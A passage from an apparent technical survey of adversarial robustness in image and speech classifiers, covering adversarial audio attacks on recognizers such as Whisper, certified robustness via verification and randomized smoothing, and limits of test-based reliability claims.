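A linear model predicts how an attack's effect depends on the share of input numbers it can change. Suppose the attack can change only a random share s of them, each by at most ε. The largest possible change in the output is ε times the sum of the absolute weights on those numbers, and that sum is on average s times the sum for the whole input. An attack on a tenth of the numbers must therefore change each one by ten times as much to match an attack on all of them. If the limit is on the L2 size of the change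 instead, the effect shrinks to about √s of its full size, so an attack on a tenth of the numbers needs a limit only √10, or about 3.2, times as large.

Real networks followed this rule closely. When Godfrey and colleagues plotted the success rate against ε × s for L-infinity limits and ε × √s for L2 limits, the curves for different shares almost coincided. Success dropped markedly only when the attack could change less than about 10% of the dimensions, which is about 15,000 numbers for a 224 by 224 colour image.

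This supports the explanation that many small changes add up in a roughly linear way. It is weaker evidence about image resolution, because these networks kept the same weights, while a network trained on smaller images can learn different ones. The rule also covers only randomly chosen numbers and directions, and an attack that chooses them carefully could succeed with fewer.

### From sound wave to text

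A speech recognizer makes many linked decisions about each recording, so an altered sound can affect more than the word it falls in. DeepSpeech, the system that Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, tested, works in four steps:

1. The recording supplies 16,000 numbers per second.
2. A fixed calculation divides these into 50 frames per second and describes each frame by the strength of the sound at different frequencies. This reduces the number of inputs.
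3. A recurrent network processes the frames in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. For each frame, it gives a probability to every letter, to a space and to a blank symbol.
4. A decoder looks for the most likely text, merging repeated letters and removing blanks. The sequence "a a b blank blank b" becomes "abb".

Information from an altered frame can therefore influence the letters that follow. The effect can spread further in Whisper, an open speech recognizer from OpenAI. Its encoder processes the sound, and its decoder then writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the sound and on the tokens already written, so one wrong token can affect all the later ones.

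*TransferBreaker* (2026) compares the resulting errors by word error rate, the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if a system adds many words. On altered Arabic speech, Whisper's rate was 164.2%, because it repeated itself or wrote fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one case, a Portuguese sentence about a late train was transcribed as a subtitle credit, and a reader can't tell from such a transcript alone that it is wrong.

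Models that give a separate output for each frame tend to make more local errors, mostly missing or substituted words. Their error rates can still exceed 100% when they break words into several wrong fragments, as one model did on Portuguese, where its error rate was 171.0%.

Whisper can also omit the rest of the speech if its decoder too early produces the token that ends a transcript. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) examines changes that affect this token.

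### The first targeted tests on speech

Researchers usually give the size of a change to a recording in decibels relative to the speech. Every 20 decibels is a factor of ten in amplitude, so a change 40 decibels below the speech has 1% of its amplitude. Some papers compare the peak amplitudes of the two signals and others compare their L2 norms, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

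Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public speech collection, and chose ten wrong transcripts for each. In every case, they found a change to the audio that made the model output the exact chosen text. On average, the change's peak was 31 decibels below that of the speech, or about 3% of its amplitude, and 95% of the changes were between 15 and 45 decibels below the speech.

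Producing a chosen transcript required a search with many small steps. A single step along the gradient, which often works on images, lowered the loss at first but soon stopped helping. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the frequency calculation and the repeated steps of the recurrent network, which make the response strongly nonlinear. A single step could still cause an unspecified error. The linear explanation therefore fits these audio results less well than it fits image classifiers.

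The changes were also fragile. Random noise too weak to affect the transcript of ordinary audio removed the chosen text, as did playing the sound through a loudspeaker and recording it again. Larger changes could survive some added noise or MP3 compression.

Listeners could often hear these changes. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, made use of masking, in which a loud sound can hide a quieter one at a nearby frequency. They limited the change at each frequency to what the speech would mask, instead of limiting its overall size. They tested 1,000 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, on Lingvo, then a state-of-the-art recognizer.

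Lingvo had a word error rate of 4.47% on the unaltered clips and transcribed 58.6% of them without error. It transcribed each of the 1,000 altered clips exactly as the wrong sentence chosen for it.

Qin and colleagues then recruited 80 people online to listen to clips. The listeners reported noise in 19% of the unaltered clips, 23% of the clips with masked changes and 66% of the clips made by Carlini and Wagner's earlier method. Direct comparison made the masked changes easier to notice. When listeners heard a clip with and without the masked changes, they picked the unaltered version as more natural 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

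The masked changes failed under simulated room echoes. Changes designed for many different simulated rooms produced the exact chosen text in more than 60% of tests, but they were easy to hear. Masking these changes reduced the success rate to about 50%, and listeners still heard noise in 83% of the masked clips. Qin and colleagues did not get the method to work with a real loudspeaker and microphone.

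The overall size of a change is thus an even poorer guide to what people notice in sound than in images. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) limits changes to 30 decibels below the speech but acknowledges that this "is not a perceptual guarantee", so it adds a test that accounts for human hearing.

### Whisper and later systems

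Whisper was trained on far more speech than the earlier systems, about 438,000 hours of English and another 243,000 hours for its multilingual versions. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested whether the extra data made it less sensitive. They used 75 LibriSpeech recordings and compared random noise as strong as the speech with worst-case changes 35 and 40 decibels weaker. They also tested a SpeechBrain model with a similar architecture, trained only on LibriSpeech. The table gives word error rates.

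| Model | Parameters | Unaltered | Random noise, as strong as the speech | Worst-case change, 40 decibels weaker | Worst-case change, 35 decibels weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny, English | 39 million | 3.4% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 99.0% |
| Whisper base, English | 74 million | 3.0% | 64.7% | 81.7% | 92.8% |
| Whisper small, English | 244 million | 1.9% | 46.1% | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| Whisper medium, English | 769 million | 1.7% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 52.9% |
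| Whisper large, multilingual | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |
| SpeechBrain | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |

For the largest model, a worst-case change did about as much damage as the random noise, which had 100 times its amplitude. For a linear model this factor would be √d, which is 400 for a ten-second recording, so the measured factor is broadly similar. The comparison is rough, because a word error rate is not a linear output and a better search might find more damaging changes.

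The input dimension was the same for every model, so it cannot explain the differences between the rows. Within the Whisper family, larger models had lower error rates under both random and worst-case changes. The SpeechBrain model did much worse than the small Whisper model under random noise, but the difference was far smaller under worst-case changes. Whisper's varied training data seem to have helped mainly with random noise.

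The multilingual models first detect the language of the audio, and an error at this step can also degrade the whole transcript. Olivier and Raj used changes 45 decibels below the speech to make the medium-sized model detect the wrong language. Its word error rate then rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which were rare in its training data. For well-represented languages such as Italian, it rose by 16 to 60 percentage points.

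More recent tests still find high error rates. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) reports word error rates on altered speech of 38.46% for Whisper and 10.06% for wav2vec 2.0, another widely used speech model. The altered recordings were close to the originals according to an automatic quality score. Compressing and reconstructing them with Mimi, a neural audio codec, reduced the rates to 8.94% and 5.17%. MP3 compression halved Whisper's rate but raised wav2vec 2.0's to 17.51%. The paper also considers attacks that account for the codec, since a defence can look stronger than it is if the attack ignores it.

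Some worst-case changes to speech are so finely tuned that rounding can disrupt them. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) tested altered recordings at different levels of precision, meaning that the model stored its numbers with more or fewer digits. The recordings produced the chosen text almost perfectly at the precision used to create them, but the effect became unstable at other precisions. Small rounding differences hardly matter for ordinary speech, so two versions of a model can agree on normal recordings and still respond differently to worst-case changes.

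### Do longer recordings make speech models more sensitive?

The claim that sensitivity grows with input dimension has been tested less in audio than in images. Carlini and Wagner observed that longer recordings were easier to turn into a given sentence, while longer target sentences were harder to produce, with each extra character requiring about 0.1 decibels more distortion. The two effects roughly cancelled out, but Carlini and Wagner could not establish this with statistical confidence.

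They found that removing speech from a transcript takes a smaller change to the audio than creating new words. A longer recording contains more sounds, so an attack can keep those that already fit the target and suppress the rest. This partial explanation has little to do with the number of inputs.

Making a recording longer is also a poor equivalent of adding pixels to a picture. Twice as much speech has twice as many input numbers but also about twice as many words to recognize. If the change is limited to a fixed number of decibels below the speech, the amount of change available for each word stays about the same.

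A higher sampling rate is a closer equivalent because it adds numbers without adding words. But a recognizer that converts every recording to 16,000 numbers per second discards the extra numbers, just as the CLIP-based networks resized every picture to 224 pixels. A fair test would be to train separate recognizers on the same speech at several sampling rates and report both the average change per number and the total distance.

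## Can the response to small changes be bounded before deployment?

The attacks on images and speech found damaging changes, but a better search might have found smaller ones. If a change of L2 size 0.3 makes a network misclassify a picture, the nearest error is at most 0.3 away. A proof can set a lower bound on that distance. If it shows that no change of size 0.1 or less can alter the network's answer, then 0.1 is a certified radius, and the nearest error is between 0.1 and 0.3 away.

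Tested robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a particular attack. It can overestimate the network's robustness, because another attack may change more of the answers. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and with a proof that no change up to a stated size alters the answer. It can underestimate robustness, because a robust image may have no proof yet.

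### Multiplying the layers

A certificate needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the law of robustness gives only a lower bound. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes the standard calculation for a network that chooses between two classes by the sign of a score. If the score is 5 and the Lipschitz constant is at most 10, the score cannot reach zero within an L2 distance of 5/10 = 0.5 of the input. With more classes, the calculation compares the top class with each of the others and keeps the smallest distance.

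Multiplying the norms of the layers gives a simple upper limit on the constant. A layer's norm is the most it can stretch any vector, and a ReLU never stretches anything. Ten layers, each with a norm of 2, give a limit of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which reduces the certified radius in the example from 0.5 to 0.005.

The product of the layers' norms is usually far too large because it assumes that each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. In the network for |p − q|, the first layer computes p − q and q − p and has a norm of 2. The second layer adds the two ReLU outputs and has a norm of √2, so the product is 2.83, twice the true constant of 1.41. The second layer stretches most when both units give the same output, but one of them is always zero. If each of the five successive pairs of layers in a ten-layer network doubled the estimate in this way, the product would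 be 32 times too large.

Developers can avoid most of this slack by choosing layers that preserve length. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without stretching it, so the product stays at 1 however many layers there are. Convolutions are harder to control. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution whose edges wrap around preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. They therefore use shifts to mix information between neighbouring positions, and orthogonal matrices and absolute values for the rest.

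This design kept improving with size on ImageNet, where earlier networks of this type had levelled off. On a subset of 400 classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy for input changes of L2 size up to 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, the largest networks at first gained ordinary accuracy but lost certified accuracy, a case of over-fitting in robust training. Adding computer-generated training images solved this problem.

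### Splitting the problem at each ReLU

Exact verification determines whether any input in a chosen region makes a network break a stated rule, such as "the label stays the same". If we fix whether each ReLU unit is on or off, every output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and standard methods for linear inequalities can check the rule. But each unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so 300 such units give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

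Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but every known method for finding one or proving that none exists takes exponential time in the worst case.

Verifying a ReLU network is difficult because such networks can encode logic puzzles. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). The clause "a or b or not c" equals 1 − max(0, c − a − b), which is 0 only when a and b are false and c is true. A network can compute many such clauses, and other units can check that every input is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve any puzzle of this kind quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

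Many practical cases are easier. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the Reluplex algorithm temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, then fixes the inconsistencies as it goes. It splits a unit into two cases only when it has to, and it often doesn't have to. Katz and colleagues used it on networks with 300 units and five inputs for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

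Newer verifiers avoid much of the search by calculating limits on each unit's output. Suppose p and q both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and we want to prove that |p − q| never exceeds 0.3. The difference z = p − q lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so either unit could be on. Each unit's output is at most 0.2, and adding these maximums gives a bound of 0.4, which is too loose to prove the limit of 0.3.

Linear bounds are tighter because they preserve the units' shared dependence on z. In this range, the first unit's output is at most 0.5z + 0.1, and the second's is at most −0.5z + 0.1. These limits sum to 0.2, which proves the claim without splitting anything.

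In deeper networks, linear bounds are usually inexact. The verifier then picks a unit that could be on or off, treats the two cases separately and recalculates the bounds for each. Once the bounds settle a case, the verifier doesn't need to check the on and off combinations of the remaining units within it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that one team more than halved both the problem size and the running time for a control application by also discarding parts of unsettled cases.

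### What verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verifiers on 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with branching. It solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows some of the networks.

| Network | Parameters | Input numbers | Problems |
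|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Convolutional networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| Convolutional network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 |

The 94% is a poor guide to how often verification would work on a new network. VGG-16 accounts for only 18 problems, and some of those allow changes to just one pixel. The transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Several image problem sets, however, exclude cases that a basic method could already prove, which makes them harder.

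When a network has few inputs, a verifier can cover much more than a small neighbourhood around one input. The ACAS Xu problems cover ranges of aircraft positions and speeds, and another set tests whether safety rules for control tasks hold throughout a bounded space of two to six dimensions. Verifiers cannot cover the space of possible photographs in this way.

Even for small image networks, verification can leave some cases undecided. Before the contest, one contributor ran the verifier α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images for six networks trained to be easy to verify. For one CIFAR-10 network and changes of L-infinity size 2/255, certified accuracy was 66.04%, and the verifier ran out of time on another 6.58% of images. The network's true robust accuracy therefore lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a wider version, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%, so the wider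 network could be either more or less robust.

Networks like these come from certified training, which includes the calculated bounds in the loss to make proofs easier to find. Recent gains have been small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracy for ReLU networks that is 0.37 percentage points higher than the previous best, on average across CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

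A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. The competition recorded one incorrect or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, so their results can differ for inputs very close to a boundary. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal for the competition is to have proofs that another program can check.

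### Proofs from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for networks that are too large for exact verification, because it uses only their answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed the version with Gaussian noise:

1. Make many copies of the input, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
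2. Classify a small batch of copies with the original network and note the most common class.
3. Classify a larger batch, count how often that class appears, and calculate a lower confidence limit, p, for its true probability.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the class with a certified L2 radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, return no answer.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean such that a Gaussian variable falls below that point with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

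In the worst case used in the proof, the region containing 99% of the noisy copies has a flat boundary 2.33σ from the input. Of all the regions that could contain 99% of the copies, this one loses probability fastest as the input moves. If the input moves a distance r straight towards the boundary, the probability of the top class falls to Φ(2.33 − r/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. This stays above 50% until r reaches 2.33σ. Ford and colleagues used the same distance to estimate how far ordinary networks were from an error. It is a guaranteed minimum distance to a change of prediction only for the smoothed classifier, whose output is the majority vote over noisy copies.

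The guarantee is also statistical. With a confidence limit of 99.9%, there is a chance of up to 0.1% that p is too high and the radius is wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all of 100,000 copies get the same label, p is only 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. A million copies would raise the radius to about 4.3σ but require ten times the computation.

### The dimension barrier

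An L2 radius of 1.16 limits the combined change to all the numbers in an image. If all 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image change by the same amount, each can change by only 1.16/388 = 0.003, or about 0.76/255, which is less than one brightness step. To cover a change of 4/255 in every number, the guarantee would need an L2 radius of 6.1. With p still at 0.99, the noise would need a standard deviation of 2.6, more than twice the range from black to white.

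Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, asked whether another kind of noise could avoid this. They proved that for a broad class of methods that add independent noise from the same distribution to every number, the largest L-infinity radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Gaussian noise achieves that rate. With noise drawn uniformly from a cube, the radius shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/d.

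The barrier applies when the strength of the noise stays fixed, but larger images can sometimes tolerate more noise. If we replace each pixel with a b by b block of copies, a network can average each block, which reduces independent noise by a factor of b. The network can then handle noise b times as strong, and its L2 radius becomes b times as large. Since √d also grows by a factor of b, the guarantee per input number stays the same. Photographs with fine detail gain less, because averaging also removes the detail.

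*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that L2 guarantees also weaken as the dimension d grows, citing a limit of 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains most of the noise. For Gaussian noise, however, that radius is about σ√d, so the √d terms cancel and the limit is about 5σ at any dimension. The paper proposes smoothing two smaller images made from the original. Halving the dimension divides √d by only about 1.4, so this can reduce the problem but not remove it.

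Other methods make the noisy images easier to classify, for instance by removing the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) instead uses the internal representations of a pretrained network. It reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 84.5%, 78.2% and 40.5% for changes of size 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, presumably measured in L2, since an L-infinity change of 0.5 could turn any picture grey. On ImageNet, its method runs 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion methods but does not match their certified accuracy.

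### Less sensitivity without proof

Adversarial training tries to minimize the average, over the training images, of the largest loss within a given distance of each image. It usually looks for that largest loss by taking several small steps along the gradient. This search may miss the worst change, so the training does not guarantee a bound on the loss, even for small changes to the training images.

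With ten search steps per image, the method takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual for each pass through the training set. It also needs a lot of data. The highest-ranked CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, used 300 million computer-generated images in addition to the original training set of 50,000.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the cost in ordinary accuracy for 186 networks from that ranking. Where he could find an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture, the robust ones were less accurate on unaltered images by these averages:

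| Images | Change used in the robustness test | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2 size 0.5 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity size 8/255 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity size 8/255 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | L-infinity size 4/255 | 8.5 points |

About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 networks for 8/255 used extra data, which would probably have helped an ordinary network too, so the true loss of accuracy may be larger than these averages.

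RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. It can miss weaknesses in an unusual design, as it did with MeanSparse, a component that suppresses small variations inside a network. A CIFAR-10 network with this component scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack that replaced the component with a smoother approximation when calculating gradients reduced the score to 73.10%, and the network now ranks second. Bunzel's comparison still uses the higher figure.

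### Current robust accuracy

The table compares leading results from attacks with results from proofs. All the certificates in it are deterministic, so they do not depend on random samples.

| Images | Largest change | Evidence | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 8/255 | Attack | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 8/255 | Proof | 57.19% | 35.49% | Ladner and colleagues |
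| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 2/255 | Proof | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | Attack | 95.51% | 87.28% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.42 | Proof | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L-infinity 4/255 | Attack | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | L2 0.14 | Proof | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2 1 | Proof | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

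Each row describes a different network, so the gap between an attack row and a proof row does not measure the uncertainty about any one network's robustness. The networks that do best under attack have no useful certificate, so their true robust accuracy could be well below the tested figure. Both of Bunzel's tested figures are for networks with the MeanSparse component, and a tailored attack might lower them too.

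The gap is widest on ImageNet. In a 224 by 224 image, an L-infinity change of 4/255 can have an L2 size of up to 6.1, about six times the largest certified size in the table. If all the numbers in the image change by the same amount, a certified L2 size of 0.14 covers a change of only about a tenth of a brightness step in each.

Methods that use random noise certify larger changes on ImageNet, but each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7% at a radius of 1.5, and 72.3% accuracy on unaltered images. This is the best result among the methods it compares, though it may not compare every current method.

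### Changes and inputs outside the certificate

Each certificate covers only the kind of change its designers specified. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a great deal. A patch covering 1% of a 224 by 224 image contains about 1,505 numbers, and turning them all from black to white is a change of L2 size 39, far larger than the certificates in the table cover. *CertMask* (2025) therefore uses a separate procedure for square patches that cover up to 3% of an ImageNet picture, but a patch certificate does not cover faint noise over the whole image.

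Natural changes, such as a new camera angle, also need their own certificates. One set of problems in the 2026 competition covers an indoor camera that moves or turns slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The examples are this small because even a tiny movement can affect many pixels. Another set covers digits that a generator has slanted, and a proof for that set applies only to slanted images that the generator can produce.

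*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies smoothing to the training labels rather than the input, to guarantee that a prediction would stay the same if someone had altered a limited number of those labels. The guarantee does not cover changes to the image.

A certificate for one image does not apply to another. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates how often the method will succeed on new images from the same source, but not on images from elsewhere. A developer can calculate a new certificate for each input the deployed model receives. This takes one evaluation for a network with a known Lipschitz constant, and perhaps 100,000 for randomized smoothing.

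Even then, the certificate shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is right. In the earlier example of a classifier far from its training data, the difference between the two class scores was 0.5t at distance t. If the Lipschitz constant of that difference is 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5t/0.5 = t, so it grows as the input moves further from the training data. An input 20 units away would have a certified radius of 20 even if the predicted label were wrong.

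## What follows for testing and reliability?

People who rely on a system usually want to know how often it will be wrong in use. Certificates for single answers cannot establish this error rate. Most of the evidence for it comes from test sets, and even a perfect test score supports only a fairly weak claim about it.

### What a perfect score proves

If a system's true failure rate were 3/n, it would have a (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5%, chance of handling n independent test cases without a failure. When a system does this, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is therefore about 3/n. Ten thousand cases without a failure give a limit of 0.03%, and a limit of one in a million requires three million. With a single failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need 4.7 million cases to reach one in a million.

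A camera recording 30 frames per second produces three million frames in 28 hours, but neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so the footage provides far fewer than three million independent cases. If developers repair a failure and rerun the same cases, they cannot claim the limit, because they have fitted the system to those cases.

The limit applies only to inputs from the source that supplied the test cases. If one input in a thousand comes from a different source and the system gets a fifth of those wrong, it will fail on at least 200 inputs in a million, no matter how few errors it made in testing.

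### The gap to certified systems

Industries that certify aircraft and cars sort functions into safety levels that roughly correspond to tolerable failure rates. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, compared these levels with the accuracy of neural networks. In aviation, the tolerable rates range from one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk functions to one in a billion hours for the most critical. IEC 61508, a standard that applies across industries, also sets limits per use for equipment needed only occasionally, from one failure in ten uses to one in 10,000.

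The best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 misclassified more than one image in a hundred, even when they were allowed five guesses per image. Lohn calculates that a classifier handling ten images per second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to stay below one failure in a thousand hours. Demonstrating this under the 3/n rule takes 3,000 hours without a failure, or 108 million images. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about 340,000 years.

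The calculation is too strict because it treats every misclassified image as a failure of the whole system. Lohn points out that a system can be more reliable than its parts. The car industry's standard, for example, lets two independent components at level B replace one at level D, the most demanding level. He also quotes warnings from standards for military systems and aircraft software that nobody can measure software's failure probability the way they measure hardware's. The rates are therefore a guide to the size of the gap rather than a requirement to meet. But a 1% error rate is about 360,000 times Lohn's figure, so small gains in accuracy would not close the gap.

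### Gradual on average, abrupt for one image

Engineers call a system brittle if it works well within some limits but fails as soon as it leaves them. Lohn argues that neural networks are less brittle than their reputation suggests. He altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures in ten ways, including blurring, adding noise, darkening and covering parts of the image. He applied each alteration at ten strengths and tested five standard networks on the results. Accuracy mostly fell gradually. Under Gaussian blur, it fell roughly linearly and then levelled off well above chance. Some declines were more sudden, and covering many small patches reduced accuracy more than covering one large patch of the same total area.

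Lohn makes the same argument for speech. Deep Speech 2, a speech recognizer from the 2010s, had a word error rate of 3.1% on one set of news text read aloud, against 5.0% for people. On real noisy recordings, its error rate was 21.6%, against 11.8% for people. The system's accuracy fell more than the listeners' did, but neither failed completely. Lohn acknowledges that the system's training data may have included similar accents and noise, so these recordings may not all have been outside its training domain.

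Average accuracy can decline smoothly even when every individual failure is abrupt. Suppose a network labels each of 1,000 pictures correctly up to some blur strength and incorrectly beyond it, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Average accuracy then falls in a straight line as blur increases. Lohn's curves are useful for estimating how many errors a rainy day will cause, but they do not show that a network's answer to a particular picture changes gradually.

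For individual pictures, a network's confidence in the correct class often changes suddenly. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved or resized objects one pixel at a time and plotted this confidence. In their examples, it dropped steeply between pictures that look identical to people.

### One-pixel shifts

To find out how common such jumps are, Azulay and Weiss tested six convolutional networks on 1,000 random ImageNet pictures. They made one fixed change to each picture, without searching for a harmful one. In the mildest version, they cropped a square from the picture and shifted the crop by one pixel. In others, they shrank the picture, placed it on a larger background and moved or enlarged it by one pixel. Shifting the crop changed the top answer for 5% to 14% of pictures, depending on the network. Moving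 a shrunken picture on a black background changed it for 11% to 29%.

Shifting an image slightly can change what the later layers of a convolutional network receive, even though the network applies the same filters everywhere in the image. This happens because most of these networks discard some positions between layers to save computation. Suppose a unit's outputs along a row are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, and a one-pixel shift changes them to 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. If the next layer keeps only the first, third, fifth and seventh values, it receives 0, 0, 0, 0 in the first case and 0, 1, 0, 0 in the second.

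Blurring the row before discarding values fixes this in a linear network. With blur weights of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, the retained values are 0, 4, 4, 0 before the shift and 1, 6, 1, 0 after it, and both add up to 8. A ReLU that subtracts 5 from each value makes the totals differ again, at 0 and 1. (Azulay and Weiss print the second total as 6, which leaves out the subtraction.) Networks with added blur still changed their answer for about 15% of shrunken pictures.

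Training could in principle teach a network to ignore shifts, since developers routinely train on randomly placed crops. Azulay and Weiss found that this works only for pictures that resemble the training set, and ImageNet's photographers tend to centre the subject and fill the frame with it. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer for test pictures with close matches in the training set, but it did up to about 30% of the time for pictures with no close match, even though all of these pictures were ordinary crops of ImageNet photographs.

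Here over-fitting in the broad sense and sensitivity are the same failure. The networks learned to ignore a dog's position when the dog fills the frame, but this did not carry over to a small dog in a cluttered scene. A sensitivity test that uses only typical pictures would miss this failure.

Training on far more pictures does not reliably make a model less sensitive to small image shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a slight turn of the camera, in which one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side. They measured the effect of a random one-pixel shift and of the most harmful one. DINOv2 and open-CLIP both had much more training data than the older ResNet-50, but only DINOv2 was more stable.

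| Network | Label changed by a random shift | Label changed by the worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| open-CLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Their headline figure of about 40% is for a stricter measure. They used each network's internal description of a picture to find its closest match among 1,300 pictures of the same class. The worst one-pixel shift changed the match for 38% of pictures with DINOv2 and 43% with open-CLIP. A changed match matters for image search, but it is not a wrong label, because both matches belong to the same class.

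Crop selection, the remedy in the last row, needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every crop of the picture, and only the highest-scoring crop goes to the network. After a small shift, the same crop is usually still available and still scores highest. The method fails when that crop moves out of the frame or a higher-scoring one enters. It reduced DINOv2's accuracy from 84.1% to 82.4%, because the highest-scoring crop is not always the most informative.

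### Neighbouring video frames

Video provides small changes that nobody designed. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues took one frame from each of 3,139 videos and up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four people checked the neighbouring frames and removed about a fifth of them because the scene had visibly changed or the label was wrong. A network scored a point for a video only if it classified every remaining frame correctly.

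Across 45 networks, median accuracy was 16 points lower by this measure than on single frames in one collection, and 10 points lower in the other. Training on video frames raised accuracy but did not reliably shrink the drop. On the first collection, it raised a ResNet-50's single-frame accuracy from 67.5% to 80.8%, but the network still lost 15 points when every frame had to be right. Training with added noise did not help, and a network trained to resist worst-case perturbations lost only slightly less than others of similar accuracy.

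The measure is demanding, since a classifier that erred independently on 1% of frames would get all 21 frames right only 81% of the time. A drop of 16 points can therefore come from rare, brief errors. These hardly matter for a video archive, but they could matter a great deal for a braking system that acts on the latest frame.

### Newer image models

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and reply in text. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) made eight shifted copies of each picture, moving it sideways by 4 to 16 pixels and wrapping the columns pushed off one edge around to the other. About 8% of the shifts changed GPT-4o's answer, and 19% of pictures had at least one shift that did. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 7% and 17%. If GPT-4o's changed answers had been spread randomly across all the shifts, about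 half of the pictures would have been affected, so the instability is concentrated in certain pictures.

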